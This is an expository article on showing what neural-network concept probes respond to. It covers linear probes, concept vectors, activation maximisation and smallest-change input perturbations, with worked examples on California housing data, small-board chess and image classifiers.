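# Showing concepts in a network's input: what perturbed images, text and other data reveal, and where they mislead

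## Concepts, probes and the idea of showing a concept in the input

Input-space visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what some part of a neural network responds to. A program starts from an existing input or from random noise and changes it until the chosen part responds strongly, and a person then looks at the result. The input can be a photograph, a chess position, a sentence or a row of a table. The part can be a single artificial neuron or something that represents a concept, meaning a property of inputs that people can name and label, such as "contains a car". For a concept, researchers first train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the concept from the network's internal numbers. The program then changes the input to raise the probe's output.

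In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet50, a widely used network for classifying photographs. On photographs left out of the training, the probes were right about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then built an image, starting from random pixels, to activate the "car" probe. The image shows features of cars, but also stretches of road and vegetation.

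Such an image fits several explanations equally well. The network may have no representation of cars separate from streets. It may have one, but the probe may rely on the wrong features. Or the search may have added road texture simply because texture is easy to add.

### Activations, probes and concept vectors

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and these numbers are the layer's activations for that input. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, takes as input a stack of 8-by-8 grids that encode the current position and the seven before it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines 20 layers, each of which outputs 8 × 8 × 256, or 16,384, numbers. Any one of these numbers may mean nothing to a person. Together they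 represent the position as a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions, and researchers who use probes hope that positions with a given property lie on one side of that space and positions without it on the other.

A linear probe tests this hope. The researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, runs them through the network with its weights fixed, and records the activations **z** at the chosen layer. The researcher then trains a list of weights **v**, one per activation, and an offset *b* to make the weighted sum **v** · **z** + *b* positive for inputs with the concept and negative for the rest. For the car probe and others like it, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 50 photographs of each sort for training and 100 of each for testing. For concepts that come in degrees, such as how freely a player's pieces can move, McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of weighted sum to a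 numerical score.

The list of weights **v** is the concept vector, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) named the concept activation vector (CAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The probe's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the concept vector is perpendicular to it. A step along the vector raises the probe's score more than a step of the same length in any other direction. In the standard example, "striped", an analyst trains the probe to distinguish photographs of striped things from random photographs. The sets can be small. In one of their tests, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

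A method that takes less computation trains no classifier and instead subtracts the average activations of inputs without the concept from the average of those with it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost identical vectors with ten training examples and different ones with 50, although the pictures built from the vectors typically looked the same.

Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector. This is because a layer usually has far more activations than the researcher has examples, which makes it easy to find a boundary that sorts the training examples perfectly. In ResNet50, such a boundary existed for all 148 object concepts. Only accuracy on new inputs counts as evidence, and even that needs a baseline for comparison. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained two more sets of probes as controls. One set was given the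 raw chess position instead of the activations, and the other was trained to predict random numbers.

### What a good probe leaves open

Each layer of a network works only from the previous layer's output, so it can keep or lose information about the input but cannot add any. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an image with scrambled pixels, which holds exactly as much information as the original but is much harder to read. A layer can rearrange information so that a simple probe, in this case a weighted sum, can extract it. In AlphaZero, probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate grow more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes the threat along the way. A probe for the number of pieces on each side already does well on the raw input, so its success at a later layer is not evidence that the network computed anything.

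High accuracy shows that information about the concept is available at a layer, but not which features of the input supply it. Suppose a hypothetical layer has two activations, one that rises with wheels and one that rises with asphalt, and training has produced a car probe with weights (1, 1) and offset −3. A photograph of a car on a street, with activations (2, 3), scores 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 and is correctly classified as "car". A meadow, at (0, 0), scores −3 and is correctly classified as "no car". But an empty motorway at (0, 4) scores 1 and is classified as a car, while a car in a showroom at (2, 0) scores −1 and is missed. Accuracy will stay high if the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs and that collection has few empty motorways and few showrooms. Asphalt is a spurious cue here, a feature that predicts the concept in the data without being part of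 it. An input built to raise this probe's score will contain asphalt as well as wheels, because the weights count both equally.

McGrath and colleagues give the same warning about their own chess probes. A probe that succeeds on new positions must rely on something that carries over to them, but this could be a feature correlated with the human concept rather than the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues go further and argue that a probe is more likely to pick up spurious cues than to represent the intended concept alone.

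Whether the network uses the information is a separate question, because a layer can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Kim and colleagues used concept vectors mainly to test this. They computed whether a small push of the activations along the "striped" vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". A picture of what excites the probe cannot replace that test, because the search for the picture uses the probe's output and not the network's.

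### Three ways of looking at a concept vector

The simplest way to show a concept is with dataset examples. The researcher sorts existing inputs by how closely their activations align with the concept vector and looks at the ones that rank highest. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector trained on photographs of chief executives, pinstripes ranked highest. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women in neckties. Because these pictures are real, any odd details in them did not come from a search procedure.

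Top-ranked photographs can be hard to interpret because a real picture contains many things at once. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. The car probe has the same problem. Its top-ranked photographs were scenes with cars, roads and buildings, but a probe that had learned only cars might well rank the same photographs highly, since cars usually appear near roads and buildings.

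Activation maximisation does not depend on existing pictures. The search starts from random noise, computes how to change each pixel to increase the response, takes a small step, and repeats. It looks for the pattern that produces the highest response, including combinations of features that may not occur together in any existing scene. However, an unconstrained search tends to end in more noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network classifies as a bell pepper but in which no person would recognise anything. Researchers therefore add a prior, meaning any constraint or generative model that keeps the search close to natural-looking inputs. For the car image, the prior consisted of random rotations, scalings and crops between steps, which discourage patterns that raise the response only at one exact placement of the pixels.

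The remaining method, which Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) developed for probes in *Concept backpropagation*, starts from one input and looks for the smallest change that makes the probe's output reach a chosen value. It shows what would have to be different in that input for the concept to be present. For a chess position in which the queen is safe, for example, it finds a handful of pieces to add or remove so that the queen is threatened. Most of the input stays the same, so a reader can compare before and after, but another position may need a quite different change. In photographs, the smallest sufficient change may be one that people cannot see. Nguyen and colleagues cite a school bus that a network relabelled as an ostrich after a slight alteration. This kind of search therefore needs a prior as well.

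The smallest-change method could test the car probe by starting from a photograph of an empty road. If the search added something like a car, that would be evidence that the probe detects cars, whereas adding only more asphalt would be evidence against it.

### Network, probe and search

Every picture made in these ways depends on the network, the probe, and the search with its prior. With dataset examples, the collection takes the place of the search, and only what it contains can be shown. An oddity in the picture can come from any of these.

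In the layer with two activations, the network kept wheels and asphalt apart, but the probe mixed them. Adding photographs of empty motorways to the training examples without cars could correct the concept vector without changing the network. Now suppose that the layer has only one relevant activation, which rises in the same way for wheels and for asphalt. No linear probe on that layer can tell the two apart, whatever photographs it is trained on. The two concepts are entangled, meaning that the network's representation of one cannot change without the other's changing too. The image built from noise could show a car on a road in both cases, but the cause would be a fault in the probe in the first case and a property of the network in the second.

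Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes on the same layer using outlines that marked where the object was in each photograph. With these probes, the same search produced cars with less road around them. The network had not changed, so at least part of the road in the original car image came from how the first probe had learned "car".

The effect of the search method is easiest to see when no probe is involved. Nguyen and colleagues compare the images that seven methods, each with a different prior, produced for the same output units of one network. The images differ a great deal, and since the network was the same, the differences must come from the methods. With priors that only smooth the image locally, the image for the "bell pepper" unit shows several scattered fragments of pepper. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin and not the whole vegetable, or it may be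 easier for a search that adjusts pixels separately to add another shiny patch than to assemble one pepper. Nguyen and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. When the search instead runs through the codes of a generator, the colours and overall structure look much more natural, but much of that realism comes from the generator, a second network trained to output realistic images.

A feature of a picture can come from the network, the probe or the search's prior, and the way to find out which is to change one and hold the other two fixed. To compare probe accuracy, McGrath and colleagues used the same probing procedure and the same set of human games at every stage of AlphaZero's training, so any change in accuracy had to come from the network. Researchers can make the same comparison with pictures if they also repeat the search with another prior and retrain the probe on other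 examples.

### Origins

Activation maximisation is older than concept vectors and began with single units. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who named it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, applied it to small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They tried nine random starting points per unit and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which visualised image classifiers, says the method was first used on networks trained without labels. Two years later, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added new constraints to the search because earlier images had been hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues then applied the technique to concept vectors, using it along with sorted photographs to check that their vectors for knitted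 texture, corgis and Siberian huskies represented those concepts. McGrath and colleagues used probes to test AlphaZero for a wide range of human chess concepts, layer by layer and over the course of training. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human games lack and gave four leading grandmasters example positions to learn them from. In the same year, Hammersborg and Strümke used trained probes to steer changes to existing inputs, testing this on housing data, small images of digits and clothing, and chess with a 6-by-6 board.

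## How the search for a perturbed input works

Concept backpropagation, Hammersborg and Strümke's smallest-change method, adds two penalties together. One is for missing the probe output the researcher wants, and the other is for moving away from the original input. A program then adjusts the input step by step to lower the total.

### The objective

The researcher first trains the probe. For a yes-or-no concept, Hammersborg and Strümke pass the probe's weighted sum through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training brings the result close to 1 for inputs with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. They also penalise the absolute size of the weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful activations towards zero. For concepts that come in degrees, they leave out the sigmoid.

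From then on the network and the probe stay fixed. The researcher picks an input *s* and a target *o*, the output that the probe should give, and the program looks for the perturbation *s\** that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · |P(L(*s* ⊙ *s\**)) − *o*| + λ₂ · dist(*s*, *s\**)

Here *s* ⊙ *s\** is the perturbed input, where ⊙ is whatever operation combines an input with a change, in the simplest case addition. L gives the chosen layer's activations for that input, and P gives the probe's output for those activations. The vertical bars take the absolute value of the difference between that output and *o*, which is the miss. The term dist(*s*, *s\**) measures how far the perturbed input is from the original. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the miss and the distance each count.

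The program reduces the sum by gradient descent, which takes small repeated steps as activation maximisation does, but downhill. Each step requires the slopes, meaning how fast the sum changes with each entry of *s\**. The program calculates them by working backwards from the probe's output, through the layers of the network, to the input. Training a network uses the same calculation, but changes the weights and keeps the inputs fixed.

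The slopes must also pass through ⊙ and the distance, so the researcher has to choose both to suit the kind of input. For a row of a table, Hammersborg and Strümke add *s\** to the row and use the Euclidean length of *s\**, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, as the distance.

The same method failed for images in preliminary experiments, because the search could reach the target by spreading faint noise over the whole picture. The researchers therefore added an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. They add *s\** to the list, decode the result, and measure the distance between the decoded image and the original.

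A chess position can't contain a fraction of a piece, so *s\** consists of two grids of yes-or-no entries, one for the pieces to remove and one for the pieces to add. The distance counts these changes and adds the output of another neural network, trained to tell legal positions from illegal ones. Because this classifier is a neural network, it supplies slopes too. Words pose a similar problem, since nothing lies halfway between two of them.

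A researcher can also change the activations first and then generate an image from them. In *FeatInv* (2025), the researchers strengthen or weaken a concept in a layer's activations, and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, turns the original and altered activations into pictures. Both runs start from the same random seed, which makes the pictures comparable. With this method the researcher chooses how to change the activations, whereas concept backpropagation searches for a change to the input.

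### The smallest change for a linear probe

If the layers before the probe are linear, the probe's output is a single weighted sum of the inputs, **w** · **x** + *b*, and a short calculation replaces the search. Suppose we want to raise the output by *t*. Any change **δ** to the input splits into a part along **w**, which we can write as *a***w**, and a part **u** perpendicular to **w**. The perpendicular part does nothing for the output, because **w** · **u** = 0. The output therefore rises by *a*‖**w**‖², where ‖**w**‖ is the Euclidean length of **w**, and this equals *t* only if *a* = *t*/‖**w**‖². By Pythagoras, the squared length of the change is *a*²‖**w**‖² + ‖**u**‖². Any **u** other than zero makes the change longer without helping, so the smallest change is

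**δ** = *t* · **w** / ‖**w**‖²

and its length is |*t*|/‖**w**‖. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper on the smallest alterations that make a classifier change its answer, uses the same projection to move an input onto the classifier's boundary. For a network that isn't linear, the method replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current input, takes the step, and starts again from the new point, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains.

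The formula changes each input in proportion to its weight. It uses no information about the data, such as which features usually occur together or how much each one varies.

Activation maximisation usually seeks the highest possible response, and it doesn't have to stay close to a starting input. Nguyen and colleagues write it as maximising *a*(**x**) − *R*(**x**), where *a* is the response and *R* is a penalty for inputs that look unnatural. The program stops when the response passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. For a linear probe without a penalty, the response has no maximum, because every step along **w** raises it. With a penalty on the squared length of **x**, the best input is a multiple of **w**, so the result is a picture of the weights. Concept backpropagation adds a scaled copy of this picture to an existing input.

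The two methods can give different results for a real network because its gradients change from one input to the next. A perturbation shows what the probe responds to near the chosen input, while an image built from noise shows what it responds to near the point where the optimization ended.

### Target, weights and starting point

With a sigmoid probe, the size of the change depends heavily on the target. An output of 0.5 corresponds to a weighted sum of 0, an output of 0.9 to about 2.2, and an output of 0.99 to about 4.6. For an input on the probe's boundary, the linear formula therefore makes the change for 0.99 about twice as long as the change for 0.9. No finite sum gives an output of exactly 1. A high target makes the change easier to see but moves the input further from where it started, possibly away from natural data.

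Only the ratio of λ₁ to λ₂ affects which perturbation is best. For a linear probe without a sigmoid, and with Euclidean distance, moving one unit along **w** reduces the miss by ‖**w**‖, which lowers the miss term by λ₁‖**w**‖ and raises the distance term by λ₂. The best perturbation therefore goes all the way to the target if λ₁‖**w**‖ is greater than λ₂, and is no change if it is smaller. With sigmoids or nonlinear layers, the best perturbation can stop partway to the target. When Hammersborg and Strümke kept λ₁ at 1 and set λ₂ to 0.1, 0.75 and 5.0 for the same picture of a garment, they got very different images.

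*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) uses nearly the same objective to explain automated decisions by finding what would have had to be different for another outcome, but it squares the gap between the output and the target. As the output nears the target, each further step reduces the squared gap by less, so for any fixed λ the search on a linear model stops short of the target, though a larger λ brings it closer. The paper's procedure is to solve the problem, raise λ, and solve it again until the output is close enough.

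Many implementations keep λ fixed anyway. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, gives several reasons, including that a nonlinear model may have no input that meets the target exactly. Kinjo also proves that minimising such a sum is equivalent to finding the most probable input under a prior that favours inputs near the original. But the user chooses this prior, and it does not describe how real data arise, so an input can be close to a photograph by this measure and still not look like a real photograph.

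In the linear case, the starting point matters little because the change always has the same direction, and only its length depends on how far the output is from the target. In a deep network, the search may end at a perturbation that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best available. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* therefore runs the search from several random initial values and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. For a concept probe, it makes sense to vary the original input too, since a feature that the search changes in nearly every input is better evidence about the probe than one it changes only once.

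### What moves the probe and what carries the concept

Suppose a car probe has a weight of 0.6 on wheels and 0.8 on asphalt, the spurious cue. The squared length of **w** is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the smallest change that raises the output by 1 is (0.6, 0.8). Wheels contribute 0.36 of that rise and asphalt contributes 0.64. The perturbed input shows more added asphalt than added wheels, which correctly describes this probe.

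The result changes with the distance measure, though. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends adding up the absolute changes, each divided by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data, because this tends to leave most features unchanged and makes the result easier to read. Suppose both features vary equally. One unit of asphalt then raises the output by 0.8 and one unit of wheels by 0.6, so the solution with the smallest distance is (0, 1.25), which adds only asphalt. If the two weights were swapped, the search would add only wheels, and the result would not show that the probe also relies on asphalt. The paper gives a similar warning about race: if the explanation changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

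The search can also change a feature that isn't a cue for the concept. Let *x*₁ = *c* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*, where *c* is the strength of the concept and *n* is unrelated noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of two sensors in a brain recording. The first picks up the response to an experiment plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best probe subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁, so its weights are **w** = (1, −1) and its output is exactly *c*.

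The squared length of **w** is now 2, so the smallest change that raises the output by 1 is (0.5, −0.5). Suppose the concept is absent and the noise is 3, which makes the input (3, 3). The search produces (3.5, 2.5), which contains the concept and slightly weaker noise. Adding the concept at strength 1 and changing nothing else would give (4, 3), but that input is at a distance of 1 from the original, while the search's result is only about 0.71 away. Someone comparing the inputs before and after the search would naturally conclude that a low *x*₂ is part of the concept, although *x*₂ does not depend on the concept.

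Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the trace that the signal leaves in the data its pattern. In the example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel other variation, and you can't tell from a single weight which of these it does. In another of their examples, the second channel carries no information about the class (its correlation with the label is only 0.04). The best classifier still gives it twice the weight of the first channel, because cancelling the noise they share raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. By the formula above, the smallest change that raises this classifier's output would alter the uninformative channel twice as much as the informative one.

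A perturbation therefore shows what changes the probe's output, which may not be what carries the concept. Finding the pattern requires data as well as the weights. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a single output, the pattern equals the weights multiplied by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, and divided by the variance of the output. If *c* has variance 1 and *n* has variance 4, the rows of the matrix are (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying by (1, −1) gives 5 − 4 = 1 and 4 − 4 = 0, so the pattern is (1, 0). *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a yes-or-no concept, the pattern points the same way as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

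*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) adds that the two directions differ in practice when used to delete a concept. In the example, deleting the filter direction leaves both features equal to *c*/2 + *n*, from which another probe can still partly read the concept. Deleting the pattern direction leaves only *x*₂, which is pure noise.

Statisticians call a feature like *x*₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age. If blood pressure rises with age, a search for the smallest change that increases the predicted risk would raise the patient's blood pressure and lower the patient's age. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*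 (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the general result for two classes with two normally distributed features, where only the first feature's average differs between the classes. Whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, the shortest move from an input to the best classifier's boundary also changes the second feature.

In a perturbed input, a suppressor looks just like a spurious cue. We can tell them apart by checking the labelled data, where asphalt correlates with cars but *x*₂ does not correlate with *c*. The distinction matters because better training examples can fix a reliance on asphalt, whereas removing *x*₂ from the other probe would only make it less accurate.

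Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, tested whether cancellation matters in the image classifier VGG16. For each neuron, they compared two directions in its input, one given by the neuron's weights and one learned from data, and measured how much of the information about the neuron's output each captured. The learned direction captured more, which they take as a sign that the weights largely serve to cancel irrelevant variation. A linear probe's weights can also cancel irrelevant variation, though the study did not test probes.

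## Tabular data and chess positions

Each column of a table and each square of a chessboard has a fixed meaning, so a reader can go through a perturbation entry by entry. A program can also often compute the concept directly from the input. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function *f* that takes a position *s* and returns a number, for example 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Computing *f*(*s*) doesn't involve the network. The probe's output P(L(*s*)) estimates *f*(*s*) from the network's activations, and this estimate may be inaccurate for inputs unlike the probe's training examples.

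The search raises this estimate. We can compute *f* on the perturbed input to check whether the concept itself has risen too. For a photograph, a person would have to judge this by eye.

### Bedrooms per occupant

Hammersborg and Strümke trained a small network to predict house values from an altered version of the California Housing dataset. The original data come from the 1990 US census and have 20,640 rows, each covering a neighbourhood of typically 600 to 3,000 people, according to Inria's *The California housing dataset*. The network received six numbers per row: median income, median house age, average rooms, bedrooms and occupants per household, and population. The concept was average bedrooms divided by average occupants, a ratio that no column contains but that can be computed from two of them.

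The search changed five rows to raise the probe's output:

| Row | Income | House age | Rooms | Bedrooms | Population | Occupants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.009 | 0.000 | +8.999 | +1.560 | +0.121 | −0.223 |
| 2 | 0.000 | +0.003 | +5.067 | +0.811 | +0.126 | −1.216 |
| 3 | 0.000 | +0.057 | +1.797 | +1.803 | −0.567 | −5.696 |
| 4 | +0.013 | +0.003 | −0.003 | 0.000 | +0.003 | −0.798 |
| 5 | +1.125 | +0.011 | −0.007 | +0.001 | −0.061 | −17.494 |

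Occupants fall in every row and bedrooms rise clearly in three, as expected for this concept. But rooms also rise in those three rows, by 9.0, 5.1 and 1.8, although the ratio does not include them. Hammersborg and Strümke interpret this as entanglement. They warn that someone who knew only that the probe worked might wrongly conclude that the network represents the ratio independently of the room count. They suggest considering rooms, bedrooms and occupants together.

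### Could these households exist?

The answer depends on the units. Hammersborg and Strümke normalised the data before training, but their paper gives neither the unit of the changes nor the starting values. We can still try each possibility on a typical neighbourhood. Based on the medians Inria lists for the original dataset, it has 1.05 bedrooms and 2.82 occupants per household, or 0.37 bedrooms per occupant.

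If the changes are in original units, those in rows 1, 2 and 4 raise this ratio to 1.01, 1.16 and 0.52. Those in rows 3 and 5 leave the typical household with −2.9 and −14.7 occupants, which makes the ratio negative. To end at or above the dataset's minimum of 0.69 occupants per household, rows 3 and 5 would have had to start from neighbourhoods with at least 6.4 and 18.2 occupants per household, but three quarters of neighbourhoods have fewer than 3.3.

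If the changes are in standard deviations, the results are even stranger. A few extreme neighbourhoods, one with 1,243 people per household, raise the standard deviation of occupancy to 10.4. The fall in row 5 would then be about 182 people per household, and even the smallest fall, in row 1, would take a typical neighbourhood below the dataset's minimum. These figures are rough, because the altered dataset may have a smaller standard deviation. A third common normalisation rescales every column to between 0 and 1, but then no value could fall by more than 1 without leaving that range. On any of these readings, row 5 started from a very unusual neighbourhood or ended at an impossible one.

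Which change is smallest also depends on the units. Near the typical neighbourhood, the ratio rises by 0.35 per added bedroom and by 0.13 per occupant removed, so in original units the smallest change that raises the true ratio would mostly add bedrooms. In standard deviations, it would mostly remove occupants, with the fall in occupancy about eight times the rise in bedrooms. A large fall in occupancy may therefore come from the scaling rather than from anything specific to the probe.

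### Why the room count rises

Scaling cannot explain the extra rooms, because a search that used the true ratio would not change the number of rooms, whatever the units. In row 1, rooms account for 97% of the squared length of the change. The distance term penalises that length, so if the search worked properly, adding rooms must have raised the probe's output.

This shows that the output depends on the room count near those rows, but that dependence may come from the probe rather than the network. Rooms and bedrooms are linked in the data. According to Inria's description, both averages can be surprisingly large in places with few households and many empty houses, such as holiday resorts. A probe trained on such data could use rooms as a spurious cue for bedrooms even if the network represented the two separately.

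A probe trained directly on the six columns would help distinguish these explanations. Rooms and bedrooms are separate columns, so if the search still added rooms with this probe, we would not need entanglement in the network to explain the original result. Hammersborg and Strümke report neither this control nor the housing probe's accuracy.

In the table, rooms rise only in the three rows where bedrooms rise, which suggests that rooms are linked to bedrooms rather than to the ratio as a whole, but five rows are too few to establish this. The changes also differ a great deal from row to row, whereas a linear network and probe would have given changes in the same direction every time, so the search's effect on one neighbourhood is weak evidence about its effect on another.

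### Adding and removing chess pieces

For chess, Hammersborg and Strümke used a network that plays on a 6 by 6 board. They had trained it for an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), over 400 rounds of 500 games against itself. In that study, they probed for each concept with 250,000 positions that had it and 250,000 that did not, taken from games between different versions of their networks. As a check, they trained probes on random labels, and these did no better than guessing.

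The new position is (*s* − *s*⁻) + *s*⁺, where *s* is the original position, *s*⁻ is a mask (a yes-or-no grid) for removing pieces, and *s*⁺ is a mask for adding them. The search can remove pieces only from occupied squares and add them only to empty ones. Moving a piece therefore takes two changes and adds 2 to the distance.

Gradient descent needs slopes, and a yes-or-no entry has none. Hammersborg and Strümke use the usual solution, which is to store a continuous number for each entry and apply a threshold to get the yes or no. Because the threshold is flat on both sides of its jump, the program substitutes a nonzero slope during the backward calculation. The resulting slopes only roughly predict what will happen when a whole piece appears.

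Without the legality classifier or a similar constraint, the search could reach its target with a position that cannot occur in a game, because chess programs often score such positions too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives the example of a position with a white pawn on the first rank, where white pawns can never stand. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, rated the position as about five pawns better for White.

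The classifier penalises illegal positions but doesn't rule them out, and it can make mistakes. Fixed rules are more reliable for checking a finished position. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, measures how much each piece contributes to an engine's evaluation by removing pieces, but never removes a king. If the engine rejects the resulting position, the program switches the side to move. If the engine still rejects it, the program counts the position as a draw. Rules like these cannot guide the search because they provide no gradient.

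### Results and irrelevant pieces

Hammersborg and Strümke show four chess examples and describe three as successful. In the fourth, the search failed to produce the concept, which they say happened more often in chess than with tables or images. In many of the changed positions, the search also added or removed pieces with no apparent connection to the queen. In one successful example, it removed White's leftmost rook and Black's leftmost knight.

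The paper is inconsistent about whose queen the search was meant to threaten. In the text, it is the queen of the player to move, but in the figure caption, it is the opponent's. The 2022 study probed only for threats to the opponent's queen, which supports the caption. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) later used a list of concepts on full-size chess networks that included threats to either queen. The difference matters because a position could be a success under one definition and a failure under the other.

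Hammersborg and Strümke say the irrelevant pieces might reflect how the network represents the threat, but they strongly suspect the cause is the discreteness of chess, which makes it hard to reach the target while obeying all the constraints. In their later paper, they add that moving a single piece usually changes the nature of a position, even if the board looks nearly the same. For example, removing a pawn between a rook and a queen exposes the queen, while removing a pawn in the far corner may do nothing, yet both changes have a distance of 1.

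We can test the suspicion by undoing the unexplained changes one at a time. If the probe's output falls when we put the missing knight back, the output depended on the knight's absence. If the classifier then rates the position as less legal, removing the knight had helped make the position look legal. If neither happens, the removal only added to the distance, and a successful search would have reversed it. Changes can also work in combination, so it's worth undoing them in groups too.

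The board is small enough for a program to try every addition or removal of one piece, and every pair of such changes, without using gradients. With 36 squares and at most 12 kinds of piece, there are no more than 432 single changes and about 93,000 pairs. If the best positions still contained seemingly irrelevant changes, the difficulty of searching a discrete space could not be the reason.

Judging relevance by eye is risky. Spinnato shows a position in which one of White's own pawns helps Black, because without it White would have checkmates in several variants of the position. A network can also infer information about one piece from others. In their later paper, Hammersborg and Strümke trained a copy of a chess network together with a module that hides as much of the position as it can while the copy still predicts the original network's moves. In one puzzle where White can checkmate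 the black king in one move, the module assigned the king low importance. They suggest that the copy inferred the king's location from a nearby rook, since the two often appear in that arrangement, and the king's importance did rise when they moved it to a less usual square. They concede that training a network to manage with fewer pieces may teach it to conceal information in the remaining ones.

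### Computing the concept on the result

For a threat to the queen, a simple program can compute *f* by listing the legal moves and checking whether any of them captures the queen. If the probe's output is high and *f* is 1, the search has created a real threat. If the output is high but *f* is 0, the search has found a position that the probe gets wrong. If both are low, the search has failed. Hammersborg and Strümke do not report *f* for their changed positions, so we can't tell which kind of failure their fourth example was.

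A fair test would use many positions and a baseline, because a few pieces placed at random will sometimes attack a queen. The share of perturbed positions with *f* = 1 should be clearly higher than the share after random legal changes of the same size.

The same comparison works for concepts that come in degrees. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses Stockfish 8 to score a concept before and after each legal move, then subtracts the first score from the second. Both scores are from the viewpoint of the player who moved, even though it is the opponent's turn after the move. A perturbed position could be scored the same way, and fixing the viewpoint would remove the ambiguity about whose queen is in danger.

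This check matters more for some concepts than for others. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tested how often concept vectors from AlphaZero gave the higher score to the position with more of the concept. For whether a particular type of piece is present, the vectors were right every time in all four layers tested. For Stockfish's overall comparison of the two sides' bishops, they were right 40% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer and the phase of the game. A search that follows one of the weaker vectors could easily find a position that scores higher but doesn't have more of the concept.

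Even when *f* confirms the threat, the probe may have responded to something else. For example, the search might add an enemy rook that attacks the queen. The probe may have detected the attack, or it may give a higher output whenever the enemy has more rooks. Moving the new rook to a square from which it attacks nothing would distinguish the two explanations. *f* would drop to 0, and the probe's output should also drop if it detects the attack.

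Later research on chess and tabular models has mostly examined activations without perturbing inputs in this way, but the test would suit some of it well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for concept vectors in an 18-layer network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level. This network reads the position as a string of characters, so a search would have to keep the string valid while editing it, but *f* would be as easy to compute as before.

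*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) probes TabPFN, a network pre-trained to make predictions for many different tables, for the intermediate values of mathematical expressions. Anyone who knows the expression can recompute these values after the inputs change. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) studies the same model with emergency department records and finds single neurons that are moderately selective for groups of diagnoses. Diagnoses are much harder to check this way, because no simple formula gives the diagnosis of a patient whose record a search has altered.

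## Images

ResNet50 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, while Hammersborg and Strümke's housing network takes six numbers. This difference is a large part of why a search that works on tables returns faint noise on pictures.

### Why the search returns noise

Suppose that colour values run from 0 to 1 and that the slope of the probe's weighted sum has an average size of 0.001 per value. Changing one value by 0.01, which nobody would notice, moves the sum by only about 0.00001. But the gradient shows which way to change each value to raise the sum, so changing all 150,528 values by 0.01 can raise it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the picture starts on the boundary of a probe with a sigmoid, this raises the output from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the picture looks the same. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the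 sum by about 0.004, because most of its contributions cancel out.

Now suppose the search could change only a patch of 22 by 22 pixels. Raising the sum by 1.5 would then mean changing each of the patch's 1,452 values by 1.04, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The Euclidean length of that change would be about 39.5, compared with 3.9 for the noise, so a penalty on this length strongly favours the noise. The slopes of a real network vary from pixel to pixel and change along the way, so a well-drawn wheel could do much better than this patch, but the noise is available to the search from the first step.

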